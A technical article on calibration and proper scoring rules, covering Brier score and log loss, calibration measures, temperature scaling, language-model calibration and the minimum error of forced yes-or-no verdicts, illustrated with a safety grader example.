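# Calibration, Proper Scoring Rules and the Incentive to Guess

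## Classifiers, calibration and proper scoring rules

A classifier is a model that gives each item a probability of belonging to some class, such as "harmful" or "correct". We can judge these probabilities in two ways. One is to check their calibration, which is how well they match observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the items it marks 70% turn out positive. The other is to use a scoring rule, a formula that scores each probability against what happened. A meteorologist published the first well-designed scoring rule in 1950, for forecasts of rain. Machine learning later adopted the idea, and developers now usually train classifiers and language models by minimising a scoring rule. The most useful are the proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. They don't settle what happens when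 somebody wants an answer and the model has only a probability.

A safety grader is a classifier or prompted language model that labels another model's outputs in an evaluation. One such grader might be given a chatbot's reply listing the household cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed. The user may have wanted to clean a bathroom safely or to produce the gas, and the conversation doesn't show which. The grader assigns a 60% probability that the reply is harmful. This is a hard item because the information available to the grader leaves the answer uncertain, so the best probability it can give is far from both 0 and 1. An item is hard only relative to the information the grader has, and a reviewer who could see the user's earlier conversations might put the probability for the same reply at 5% or 95%.

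The grader can then report 60%, give a forced verdict, or abstain. A forced verdict is a yes or no that the people running the evaluation require even when the grader is unsure. Here, the grader's answer would be "harmful". If the grader abstains, it gives no verdict and passes the reply to a person.

Only the forced verdict can be plainly right or wrong. If a panel of experts decides that the reply was harmless, the verdict "harmful" was an error. The report of 60% was not an error in the same sense, since it left a 40% chance that the reply was harmless. A report of 30% would have earned a better score under a scoring rule, but one harmless reply cannot refute a report of 60%. Abstaining makes no claim about the reply, though it takes up the reviewer's time.

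A report of 50% is a claim that can be wrong, unlike an abstention. A grader that reports 50% on each of a thousand replies implies that about five hundred of them are harmful. If reviewers find only a hundred, those reports were badly off.

### Calibration

A large collection of 60% forecasts is easy to check, although a single one is hard to fault. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic definition, in which a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events to which he gives a probability of 30% happen 30% of the time in the long run. Suppose that a grader has marked 350 replies and reviewers have since settled every one.

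| Stated chance of harm | Replies | Harmful on review | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 90% |

This invented grader is perfectly calibrated. With real data, the counts would vary by chance, so 27 or 33 harmful replies in the middle row would not be evidence of miscalibration.

Real forecasters are seldom so well calibrated. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecaster put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. In the next three bands, each about twenty points wide, it rained 10%, 29% and 40% of the time. For forecasts of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain was more frequent when the forecasts were higher, so the forecaster knew something about the weather, but he was far too confident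 when he predicted rain. Brier recommended that he adjust his scale.

A grader can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling one reply from another. In the table, 140 of the 350 replies (40%) are harmful, so a grader that ignored the text and gave every reply a 40% probability of being harmful would be perfectly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a model that always predicts the average is calibrated but can still be very inaccurate. Forecasts can also be informative but badly calibrated. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a tiny probability to the event that then happens and to no other event. Anyone who knew this habit could use his forecasts to predict what would happen.

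So a good forecaster needs more than calibration. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) describes the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no question means how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. Proper scoring rules are attractive partly because a single score reflects both calibration and sharpness.

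### Proper scoring rules

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for half a century over how to score weather forecasts. He complained that a forecaster who knows the scoring scheme can study it instead of the weather, and will then forecast something other than what he expects. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a scheme that "cannot influence the forecaster in any undesirable way", and he found one for probability forecasts.

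The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier added up the squares for both classes, rain and no rain, which doubles every score and makes the worst possible score 2. Papers still differ on which form they use, so readers should check before comparing Brier scores across papers. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from tree-based classifiers, uses the doubled form. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 in the doubled form, while someone who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

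To see why the score is hard to play, let *p* be the probability of harm that the grader believes and *r* the probability that it reports. ("Believes" is a convenience; for a classifier it means the best probability that the model can draw from its information.) By the grader's own lights the reply is harmful with probability *p*, and the loss is then (1 − *r*)². It is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and the loss is then *r*². The expected loss is

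*E*(*r*) = *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*².

Differentiating with respect to *r* gives

*E*′(*r*) = −2*p*(1 − *r*) + 2(1 − *p*)*r* = 2(*r* − *p*).

The slope is negative when *r* is below *p*, zero when *r* equals *p*, and positive when *r* is above *p*. The expected loss is therefore lowest only at the honest report, *r* = *p*.

The same expression has a more telling form, which Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, use in their study of AI agents that must state their confidence before they act:

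*E*(*r*) = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the expected loss added by misreporting, and it is zero when the grader reports its true belief. The second is the expected loss from not knowing the answer, and no report can reduce it. For a belief of 60%, the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so reporting 0.6 gives an expected loss of exactly 0.24. Reporting 0.5 raises the expected loss to 0.25, and reporting 1, as if the grader were certain, raises it to 0.40.

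This is the property that makes a scoring rule proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write *S*(*P*, *Q*) for the expected penalty of a forecaster who states the probabilities *P* while believing *Q*. The rule is proper if

*S*(*Q*, *Q*) ≤ *S*(*P*, *Q*) for every *P* and *Q*,

so that no report beats the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when *P* = *Q*, so that every other report does worse. Some authors, Gneiting and Raftery among them, treat the score as a reward and turn the inequality round, which changes nothing of substance.

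Log loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the other strictly proper rule that matters most in machine learning. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The expected loss of a report *r* is now −*p* log *r* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *r*), and its derivative is (*r* − *p*)/(*r*(1 − *r*)), which again is zero only at *r* = *p*. With natural logarithms, a grader that believes 60% faces these expected losses:

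| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.330 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.392 | 1.848 |
| 1 | 0.400 | infinite |

The two rules differ most in the last row. A grader that reports 1 gives the harmless outcome a probability of zero. If that outcome occurs, the logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite. The outcome has a 40% chance by the grader's own estimate, so the expected loss is infinite too. The Brier score limits the loss on any single item to 1.

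The choice between the two rules can change which of two graders looks better. A grader that reports only 0 or 1 on a thousand replies and is wrong once has an excellent average Brier score of 0.001 but an infinite average log loss. A mediocre grader that always gives 90% to the class it favours, and is right nine times in ten, has a Brier score of 0.09 and a log loss of about 0.33, so it does worse on the Brier score but better on log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such disagreements persist even with unlimited data whenever the forecasters are imperfect. Propriety guarantees that the honest report is best for any one forecaster, but it does not determine a single ranking of imperfect forecasters.

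A proper score also separates the two calibrated graders from the previous example. The one in the table has an average Brier score of about 0.11, while the one that gives every reply 40% scores 0.24. Murphy's 1973 decomposition explains the difference. It splits the Brier score into three parts: the uncertainty of the outcomes, a penalty for miscalibration, and a reduction for telling items apart, which forecasters call resolution. Both graders have an uncertainty of 0.24 and no miscalibration penalty, but only the first gets a reduction for resolution, of about 0.13. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Bröcker showed in 2009 that every proper score can be split into calibration and resolution.

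Developers use these rules to train models as well as to score them. A training algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average loss, usually cross-entropy, over many labelled examples. If the algorithm had unlimited data and could search every possible model, the one with the lowest loss would report the true probability of each label given the input, and so would be calibrated. Actual training searches a limited family of models and can miss this target, as Błasiok and colleagues stress.

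### What all proper rules have in common

The theory developed over about half a century. In *Rational Decisions* (1952), Good suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates, and statisticians trace the logarithmic score to that paper. John McCarthy stated the general condition clearly in 1956. In 1971, Savage turned it into a theory of how to elicit personal probabilities, and Gneiting and Raftery later gave the result a rigorous and very general form.

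For a yes-or-no event, that result can be pictured by treating the score as a reward and plotting an honest forecaster's expected reward against the probability *p* that the forecaster believes. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, this curve is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is convex and lowest at one half. If the forecaster believes *p* but reports *r*, the expected reward is the height at *p* of the tangent to the curve at *r*. For the grader that believes 0.6, an honest report has an expected reward of −0.24, the height of the curve at 0.6. A report of 1 has an expected reward of −0.40, the height at 0.6 of the tangent at 1.

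A line that touches a curve of this shape never rises above it, so misreporting never raises the expected score. If the curve has no straight stretches, the line meets it at a single point and misreporting always lowers the expected score. Under Gneiting and Raftery's version of Savage's theorem, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule arises in this way from a convex curve (one that bends upwards throughout), and every strictly proper rule from a strictly convex one. There are infinitely many such curves, so there are infinitely many proper rules.

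### Two scores that do not elicit the belief

Many natural-looking scores fail this test. The linear score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, which is *r* if the reply is harmful and 1 − *r* if it is not. This rewards confidence in the truth, but it also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the grader's actual estimate that the reply is harmful is 60%. An honest report then scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while a report of 1 scores 1 whenever the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.60.

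A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r* expects a reward of *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). The slope in *r* is 2*p* − 1, whatever the report, so the expected reward always rises with *r* when *p* is above one half and falls when *p* is below it. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (2008), write the same score as a loss and conclude that a forecaster should always report 0 or 1 unless the belief is exactly one half. They also call this hedging, in Brier's sense of reporting something other than one's belief, although in everyday speech hedging means sounding less certain rather than more.

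Jolliffe and Stephenson also give a quick test for a score of this type, based on the ratio of the loss's slope when the event does not happen to its slope when it does. For a proper rule, this ratio must be −*r*/(1 − *r*) at a report *r*, so that the slope of the expected loss is zero exactly when the report matches the belief. The Brier score and log loss both pass. For the linear score, the ratio is −1 everywhere, and the slope of the expected loss is zero only for somebody who believes the probability is one half.

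Zero-one scoring fails differently. It gives one point if the class the forecaster considers more probable occurs, and nothing otherwise, which is how people ordinarily mark a yes-or-no verdict. A grader that is 60% confident in "harmful" earns 0.60 on average for that verdict and 0.40 for "harmless". But it earns the same 0.60 whether it reports 0.51, 0.6 or 0.99, because all of these lead to the same verdict. Reporting its true belief maximizes its expected score, but so do other reports, so Gneiting and Raftery classify the rule as proper but not strictly proper.

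A reader who sees just the verdict therefore learns only whether the believed probability is above or below one half. The ambiguous reply about cleaning products gets the same label as a clearly harmful one.

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper score for a yes-or-no event amounts to a weighted sum of scores for many yes-or-no decisions, each with its own cut-off. One decision might call for action when the probability of harm exceeds 5%, another only when it exceeds 80%, depending on how bad the two possible mistakes are. The same stated probability is used for every decision. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the Brier score weights every cut-off between 0 and 1 equally, while log loss gives far more weight to those near the ends, which is consistent with its heavy penalties for false certainty. Zero-one scoring puts all of its weight on the cut-off at one half. A rule is strictly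 proper only if every interval of cut-offs carries some weight, because otherwise a forecaster could shift its report within an unweighted interval without changing its score.

### From probabilities to answers

Savage acknowledged the practical limits of his theory in the last section of his 1971 paper. *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary on that section, quotes much of it in the original English. One limit is that a proper rule makes honesty best for an expert who cares only about the expected score, but an expert will shade the numbers if the sums are large enough to make them fear a heavy loss. Savage hoped that small or purely symbolic payments would work better.

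The other limit is that a rule can score a forecast only if the outcome becomes known. Savage's example is a geologist whose opinion influences whether a company drills a well. If he gives oil a low probability and the company doesn't drill, nobody finds out whether there was oil, so no rule can score his forecast. A grader's probability can't be scored either when a low value means that nobody reviews the reply.

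Savage, who headed one subsection "Yes, No, or Maybe is not enough", wanted doctors, geologists and weather forecasters to state probabilities, and the rest of the public to learn how to use them. Sono adds that Savage also thought scoring rules were important for multiple-choice examinations, where they could let students say how sure they were of each option. Ordinary examinations ask only for an answer, so a student who believes that an option has a 60% chance of being right must either tick it or leave the question blank.

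Language models and safety graders are often in the student's position, and the mathematics of proper scoring leaves two questions about them unanswered. The first is whether a calibrated model, which is right on 60% of the items where it reports 60% confidence, must be wrong on some of its hard items. The second is why it guesses when it could report the probability or abstain.

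## When training on a proper scoring rule produces calibration

Minimising a proper score guarantees a calibrated model only with unlimited data and a search over every possible model. In practice, developers have a finite sample, search a limited class of models, and use an optimisation method that usually stops short of the best model in that class.

Training on a proper scoring rule may not produce calibration if the model class is too limited, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which uses a fixed S-shaped curve to convert a weighted sum of an item's features into a probability. Each item in their example has a single feature, *x*. Half the items are negative, with *x* spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 3. Items with *x* below −1 are therefore all negative,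 items with *x* above 1 are all positive, and items in between have a 50% probability of being positive.

These probabilities form a staircase, which an S-shaped curve cannot match. The curve with the lowest log loss gives about 76% at *x* = 0.8, where the true probability is 50%, and about 85% at *x* = 1.2, where it is 100%. The model could be perfectly calibrated by giving every item 50%, but that flat curve has a higher log loss because it does not distinguish between the classes, so training moves away from it. In 2023 the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, still claimed that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it optimises log loss directly.

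### The post-processing gap

Anyone could lower the loss for the predictions behind that S-shaped curve without looking at the items again, by replacing each 76% with 50%, each 85% with 100%, and so on. Błasiok and colleagues build their theory on relabellings of this kind, which change each prediction based only on its value.

A predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if its expected loss under a strictly proper rule can't be lowered by relabelling, which means replacing a reported probability with another wherever it appears. Suppose a grader reports a 70% probability of harm for each reply in a group, and 60% of the replies are harmful. Changing the report to 60% cuts the average Brier score on that group by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. If 70% of the replies were harmful, no other single number would give a lower average score. A calibrated predictor's loss may still be far above the lowest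 possible.

Decision trees fit this condition well. A tree sorts items into leaves and gives each leaf one probability, which training can set freely, so any useful relabelling is already available to it. Neural networks cannot make arbitrary jumps from one probability to the next, and in practice they only need to be close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth adjustments. Let *f* be the reported probability, *y* the outcome (0 or 1) and *η*(*f*) the amount added to the report. The post-processing gap is the largest fall in the expected Brier score that such an adjustment can achieve:

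pGap = *E*[(*y* − *f*)²] − min *E*[(*y* − *f* − *η*(*f*))²].

The minimum is over adjustments that keep the result between 0 and 1 and are smooth, meaning that the adjustments to any two reports differ by no more than the reports do.

The second quantity is the smooth calibration error, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced in 2008:

smCE = max *E*[(*y* − *f*) *η*(*f*)].

Here *η* gives each reported probability a weight between −1 and 1, with the same smoothness condition. A calibrated forecaster's errors, *y* − *f*, average zero at every reported probability, so the weighted average is zero for every *η*. If a forecaster is too high around 80% and too low around 20%, a weighting that is negative near 80% and positive near 20% makes both errors add to the average instead of cancelling.

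The theorem says that each quantity limits the other:

smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 smCE.

The proof starts by expanding the square, which shows that an adjustment *η* lowers the expected loss by 2*E*[(*y* − *f*)*η*(*f*)] − *E*[*η*(*f*)²]. Since *E*[*η*(*f*)²] is never negative, the loss cannot fall by more than twice the smooth calibration error. The other bound comes from an adjustment equal to *s* times the weighting that attains the smooth calibration error, where *s* is that error. This adjustment lowers the loss by at least 2*s*² − *s*² = *s*². Trimming any adjusted prediction that lies outside the range 0 to 1 can only lower the loss further.

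Two simple predictors, on data with equal numbers of positives and negatives, show how much room the bounds leave.

| Predictor | smCE² | pGap | 2 smCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 60% for every item, with no way to tell them apart | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Says 40% for every negative and 60% for every positive | 0.0016 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The first predictor meets the lower bound exactly, and the second is close to the upper one. A model is close to calibrated when no simple relabelling of its probabilities would lower its loss by much. Because of the square, a gap of only 0.01 is compatible with a smooth calibration error of 0.1.

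Log loss can become infinite near 0 and 1, so Błasiok and colleagues adjust the log-odds, log(*f*/(1 − *f*)), which a neural network normally computes just before its final probability. When the gap and the smooth calibration error are both redefined on the log-odds, the gap is at least twice the square of the error and at most four times the error.

A deep network could carry out a smooth relabelling with a few extra layers, which gives some reason to expect a small gap after good training. A version of this argument can be proved if training minimises the expected Brier score plus *λ* times the model's complexity, and if any smooth relabelling stays within the model class and adds at most one unit of complexity. At the minimum, no smooth relabelling can then lower the expected Brier score by more than *λ*, because the relabelled model would have a lower training objective. It follows that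 the smooth calibration error is at most √*λ*. Logistic regression doesn't meet the conditions because relabelling its S-shaped curve usually produces a function outside the model class. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is still a heuristic for deep networks as they are trained in practice.

### Finite data

That proof assumes that training minimises the loss over the whole population. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, replace the population with *n* training examples and the abstract complexity with a standard penalty, *λ* times the squared size (norm) of the fitted function. If the function class contains every smooth relabelling of its members, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(*λ* + *e*), where *e* is how far from the minimum the optimiser stopped. On new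 data the bound has two more terms, one for the flexibility of the class and one for random variation in the sample.

Fujisawa and Futami work this out for kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new item with the training items. The condition on relabellings holds for the common Laplace kernel when each item has a single numerical input, but fails for the same kernel with several inputs and for the popular Gaussian kernel. Where the condition fails, they still prove a bound, but it tightens more slowly as data accumulate.

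The guarantees are also loose. For the Laplace kernel with a single input, one version of the bound on smooth calibration error is √*λ* + 30/√(*λn*) plus a small sampling term, assuming perfect optimisation. Even with the best *λ*, this bound falls to 0.1 only after about 144 million examples. The result is more useful for showing which factors matter than for certifying a particular model.

Experiments on artificial data showed the trade-off that the theory predicts. The model overfitted when the penalty was too small and underfitted when it was too large, and calibration was best in between. However, the calibration error of kernel logistic regression also approached zero under an extremely large penalty, because the model stopped distinguishing between items and predicted the overall share of positives for all of them.

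### Nearly calibrated probabilities and wrong verdicts

*The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains precisely what smooth calibration error means geometrically. The paper treats a model's predictions and the matching labels as a joint distribution, and measures how far its probability mass would have to move to reach a perfectly calibrated distribution. The smooth calibration error is always within a factor of two of that distance, so a small error means that small changes would make the model calibrated.

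Small changes in predictions can greatly affect forced verdicts. In an example adapted from Gopalan and colleagues, half of all replies are harmful, and a grader assigns a 51% probability of harm to every harmless reply and 49% to every harmful one. The grader's smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, and moving each prediction by one percentage point, to 50%, would make it perfectly calibrated. But if the evaluators flag everything above 50%, every verdict is wrong, and reversing the verdicts would make them all right.

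A perfectly calibrated grader cannot fail in this way, because no relabelling improves its expected score under any proper rule, including zero-one scoring of verdicts. Gopalan and colleagues get a weaker version of this guarantee by adding random noise of up to *σ* in either direction to each probability before anyone acts on it. For any bounded proper loss, the noisy predictions then fall short of their own best relabelling by at most a constant times *σ* + smCE/*σ*. If *σ* is the square root of the smooth calibration error (smCE), the shortfall is at most a constant times that square root. In the example, noise much larger than one percentage point makes the verdicts essentially random, so about half are wrong instead of all of them. The noise also removes the information that would have allowed perfect verdicts.

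### Calibration and informativeness

A proper score reflects both calibration and informativeness, which is called resolution in Murphy's decomposition. For example, three forecasters predicting the same data, in which 30% of the items are positive, can all be perfectly calibrated but differ widely in informativeness.

Three forecasters predict the same items, 30% of which are positive. The first gives every item a probability of 0.3. The second gives 0.5 to half the items, 50% of which are positive, and 0.1 to the rest, 10% of which are positive. The third gives 1 to the positives and 0 to the negatives. All three are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.21, 0.17 and 0.

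Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe the split in terms of relabelling, this time without any smoothness condition. The part of the loss that the best relabelling would remove is the calibration error. The part that would remain is the refinement error, which is lower for more informative predictions. For the Brier score,

expected score = *E*[(*f* − *C*)²] + *E*[*C*(1 − *C*)],

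where *C* is the true share of positives among items that receive the report *f*. Adding an overconfident copy of the second forecaster, which says 0.8 wherever the original says 0.5, shows both parts at work.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 or 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 or 0.1 (overconfident) | 0.045 | 0.17 | 0.215 |

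The overconfident forecaster distinguishes between items as well as the second forecaster does, but it scores slightly worse than the one that always says 0.3. Relabelling its 0.8 reports as 0.5 lowers its score to 0.17. Relabelling can't help the forecaster that always says 0.3, because it gives every item the same probability.

### Expected calibration error and the base rate

Most evaluations of calibration use the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, for example ten bins of equal width. In each bin, the evaluator finds the gap between the average prediction and the share of positives, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items:

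ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |average prediction in bin *b* − share of positives in bin *b*|.

On a large sample, the overconfident forecaster above has a gap of 0.3 on half the items and no gap on the others, so its ECE is 0.15. The three calibrated forecasters have an ECE of zero. ECE is therefore not strictly proper, since an informed forecaster could ignore the items and report the base rate, the overall share of positives, without worsening its ECE.

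On a finite sample, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can get a lower expected calibration error (ECE) by reporting 50% for every item. Suppose that the true probabilities of 1,000 items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecaster reports them, each of ten bins holds about 100 items, and chance alone leaves an average gap of about 0.03 between the mean forecast and the share of positives. If the forecaster instead says 50% every time, all 1,000 items fall into one bin, where chance leaves a gap of only about 0.01. A forecaster who knew the exact share of positives in the sample could report that number for every item and get an ECE of zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two strategies correctly, at about 0.17 for the true probabilities and 0.25 for the constant 50%.

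Narrower bins make the problem worse. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers the extreme case, where every distinct prediction has its own bin. If the true probabilities are all different and lie between one third and two thirds, each honest report is alone in its bin and at least one third away from its outcome. The honest forecaster's ECE is therefore at least one third, however many items there are. A forecaster who always reports slightly more than 50% gets a much lower ECE, despite being miscalibrated.

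Other calibration measures share this fault with ECE. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for all the standard calibration measures they examine, including smooth calibration error, replacing every report with the average report never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. A low calibration error is therefore little evidence of a model's quality unless a proper score accompanies it.

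### Measures that do not reward misreporting

Proper scores reward honesty, but they cannot serve as calibration measures. The forecasters that score 0.21 and 0.17 are both perfectly calibrated, and more data would not bring either score down to zero. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that shrinks towards zero for calibrated forecasters but not for miscalibrated ones, and that also makes honest reporting the best strategy, a property they call truthfulness.

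Hartline and colleagues found one for the case in which the outcomes are independent and the forecaster makes all its predictions before seeing any of them. Their measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, works as follows:

1. Pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and split the predictions into those below it and those at or above it.
2. Add up the errors (prediction minus outcome) in each group, and square each total.
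3. Add the two squares and divide by *n*².
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

The measure does not divide by the number of items in each group. Under honest reporting, each error has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the variances of independent errors add up, so without that division the expected total is the same however the items are grouped. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by pushing them all into one bin. For any set of reports, the expected measure equals the error against the true probabilities plus Σ*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*². The second term does not depend on the reports, like the *p*(1 − *p*) term in the expected Brier score.

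For a calibrated forecaster facing *n* randomly drawn items, the expected value is the Brier score divided by *n*. With 1,000 items, the first three forecasters in the table would get 0.00021, 0.00017 and 0. The overconfident one would get about 0.0225, and a larger sample would not reduce it. The measure thus clearly separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters, but gives informed forecasters only slightly better scores than uninformed ones. Hartline and colleagues also offer a fix closer to current practice, which uses squared gaps and equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

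Honest forecasts are harder to ensure when a forecaster sees each outcome before making the next prediction. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sequence of three-event blocks: a fair coin toss, then an event that never happens, then one that always does. An honest forecaster predicts 50%, 0% and 100%. The tosses will rarely split exactly evenly, so this forecaster will usually show some calibration error.

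A strategic forecaster can offset the luck of the toss. If the toss comes up positive, it also says 50% for the event it knows won't happen, and if negative, for the event it knows will happen. Exactly half of its 50% forecasts then come true, so its ECE is zero even though it hid what it knew. Under the Brier score, the false forecast would add 0.25 to its penalty in every block.

Haghtalab and colleagues make this strategy much less effective by computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the events. The forecaster no longer knows which past errors will count, so it can't reliably offset them. Honest reporting then achieves an expected error within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

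Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no calibration measure for sequences of forecasts can make honesty exactly optimal while still separating calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. If a forecaster honestly predicts a 50% chance of heads for each flip of a fair coin and it lands tails many times in a row, the forecaster looks badly miscalibrated. When later events are certain to happen, the forecaster can repair the record by predicting 50% for them instead of 100%. But such runs are so rare that the unavoidable incentive to misreport can be tiny. The researchers build a measure that comes extremely close to full truthfulness on long sequences. It ignores calibration errors small enough to be due to chance and adds a small amount of the Brier score.

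### Temperature scaling and what is known now

Much of the modern interest in calibration goes back to 2017, when Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that the deep neural networks of the time were badly overconfident. Developers often trained image classifiers of that period by passing over a fairly small dataset many times. Once a network has separated the training examples almost perfectly, it can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 1. Its confidence then exceeds its accuracy on new items. A simple relabelling of its probabilities would lower the loss on new data, even though no relabelling would lower the training loss.

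Guo and colleagues popularised a simple relabelling called temperature scaling. After training, the developer multiplies all the log-probabilities by a single positive number *β*, converts them back to probabilities and rescales these to add up to 1. The developer chooses the *β* that gives the lowest loss on examples held back from training. (The "temperature" is 1/*β*.) For a yes-or-no question, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power *β*. With *β* = 0.5, a prediction of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

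A single multiplier *β* cannot correct every pattern of errors. The overconfident forecaster in the table should report 0.5 instead of 0.8 and keep its 0.1, but any *β* that moves 0.8 close to 0.5 also moves 0.1 most of the way to 0.5. Adding a constant makes it possible to correct both reports, in this case by multiplying the log-odds by about 0.61 and then subtracting 0.85. Berta and colleagues note that imbalanced data generally call for such a constant.

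Berta and colleagues also find that a network's calibration error and refinement error reach their lowest points at different stages of training. Developers commonly stop at the lowest validation loss, a compromise that minimizes neither error. Berta and colleagues instead choose the stopping point with the lowest loss after temperature scaling, and then apply the scaling. In their experiments, this gave a lower final log loss on image datasets and on most tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples. The results on smaller datasets were less clear.

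Later studies found good calibration in many large models trained with a single pass over a huge dataset, so the 2017 finding does not apply to neural networks in general. These models are well calibrated because they have little chance to overfit examples they see only once. Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset with repeated passes often makes them miscalibrated again.

Language models fit this pattern when their only training has been to predict the next word or word fragment under log loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether such base models are also calibrated about the meaning of whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Across more than 650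 experiments, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. Many versions trained further to follow instructions were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation extends the theory of the post-processing gap. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, then slightly lowering the probability of its top answer on those questions would reduce its log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such reweighting lowers its log loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that initial training finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

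This improvement is easy to learn only if the network can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but less so for a long calculation. Base models were indeed poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, and they tended to be underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up well under 100% of the samples.

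Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly by training small add-on modules to predict a model's distribution of final answers before the model began to write. Models whose distributions the modules predicted well tended to be better calibrated. The test covered only one family of models, with up to 14 billion parameters, and one set of school mathematics problems.

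## Whether a calibrated classifier must be wrong on hard items

If a calibrated safety grader gives each of 100 replies a 70% probability of being harmful, about 30 of them will turn out to be harmless. It is tempting to conclude that the grader must be wrong about those 30. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. On a hard item, the best probability available to the classifier, *p*, lies strictly between 0 and 1.
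2. A calibrated classifier reports such probabilities.
3. The classifier must give a yes-or-no verdict on every item.
4. Its expected error rate is therefore at least the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*), the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*.

A calibrated classifier must be wrong on hard items, but calibration is hardly the reason. The errors occur because the classifier has to give a verdict without enough information.

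### The minimum error rate

Take a single item, and let *p* be the probability that it is positive given everything the classifier can observe. A "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a "no" is wrong with probability *p*. A classifier that answers at random, saying "yes" with probability *q*, is wrong with probability

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*.

This is a weighted average of the same two numbers, so it can't be lower than the smaller one. Averaging over all items gives

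expected error rate ≥ *E*[min(*p*, 1 − *p*)].

A classifier reaches this minimum by answering "yes" when *p* is above one half and "no" when it is below. Statisticians call the minimum the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits the formula to a 1968 paper by Thomas Cover.

For 100 replies that each have a 70% chance of being harmful, the possible policies compare as follows.

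| Verdicts | Expected errors |
|---|---|
| "Harmful" every time | 30 |
| "Harmful" at random, 70% of the time | 42 |
| "Harmful" at random, half the time | 50 |
| "Harmless" every time | 70 |

Answering "harmful" on a random 70% of the replies produces the right overall proportion of verdicts, but it makes 12 more errors than answering "harmful" every time.

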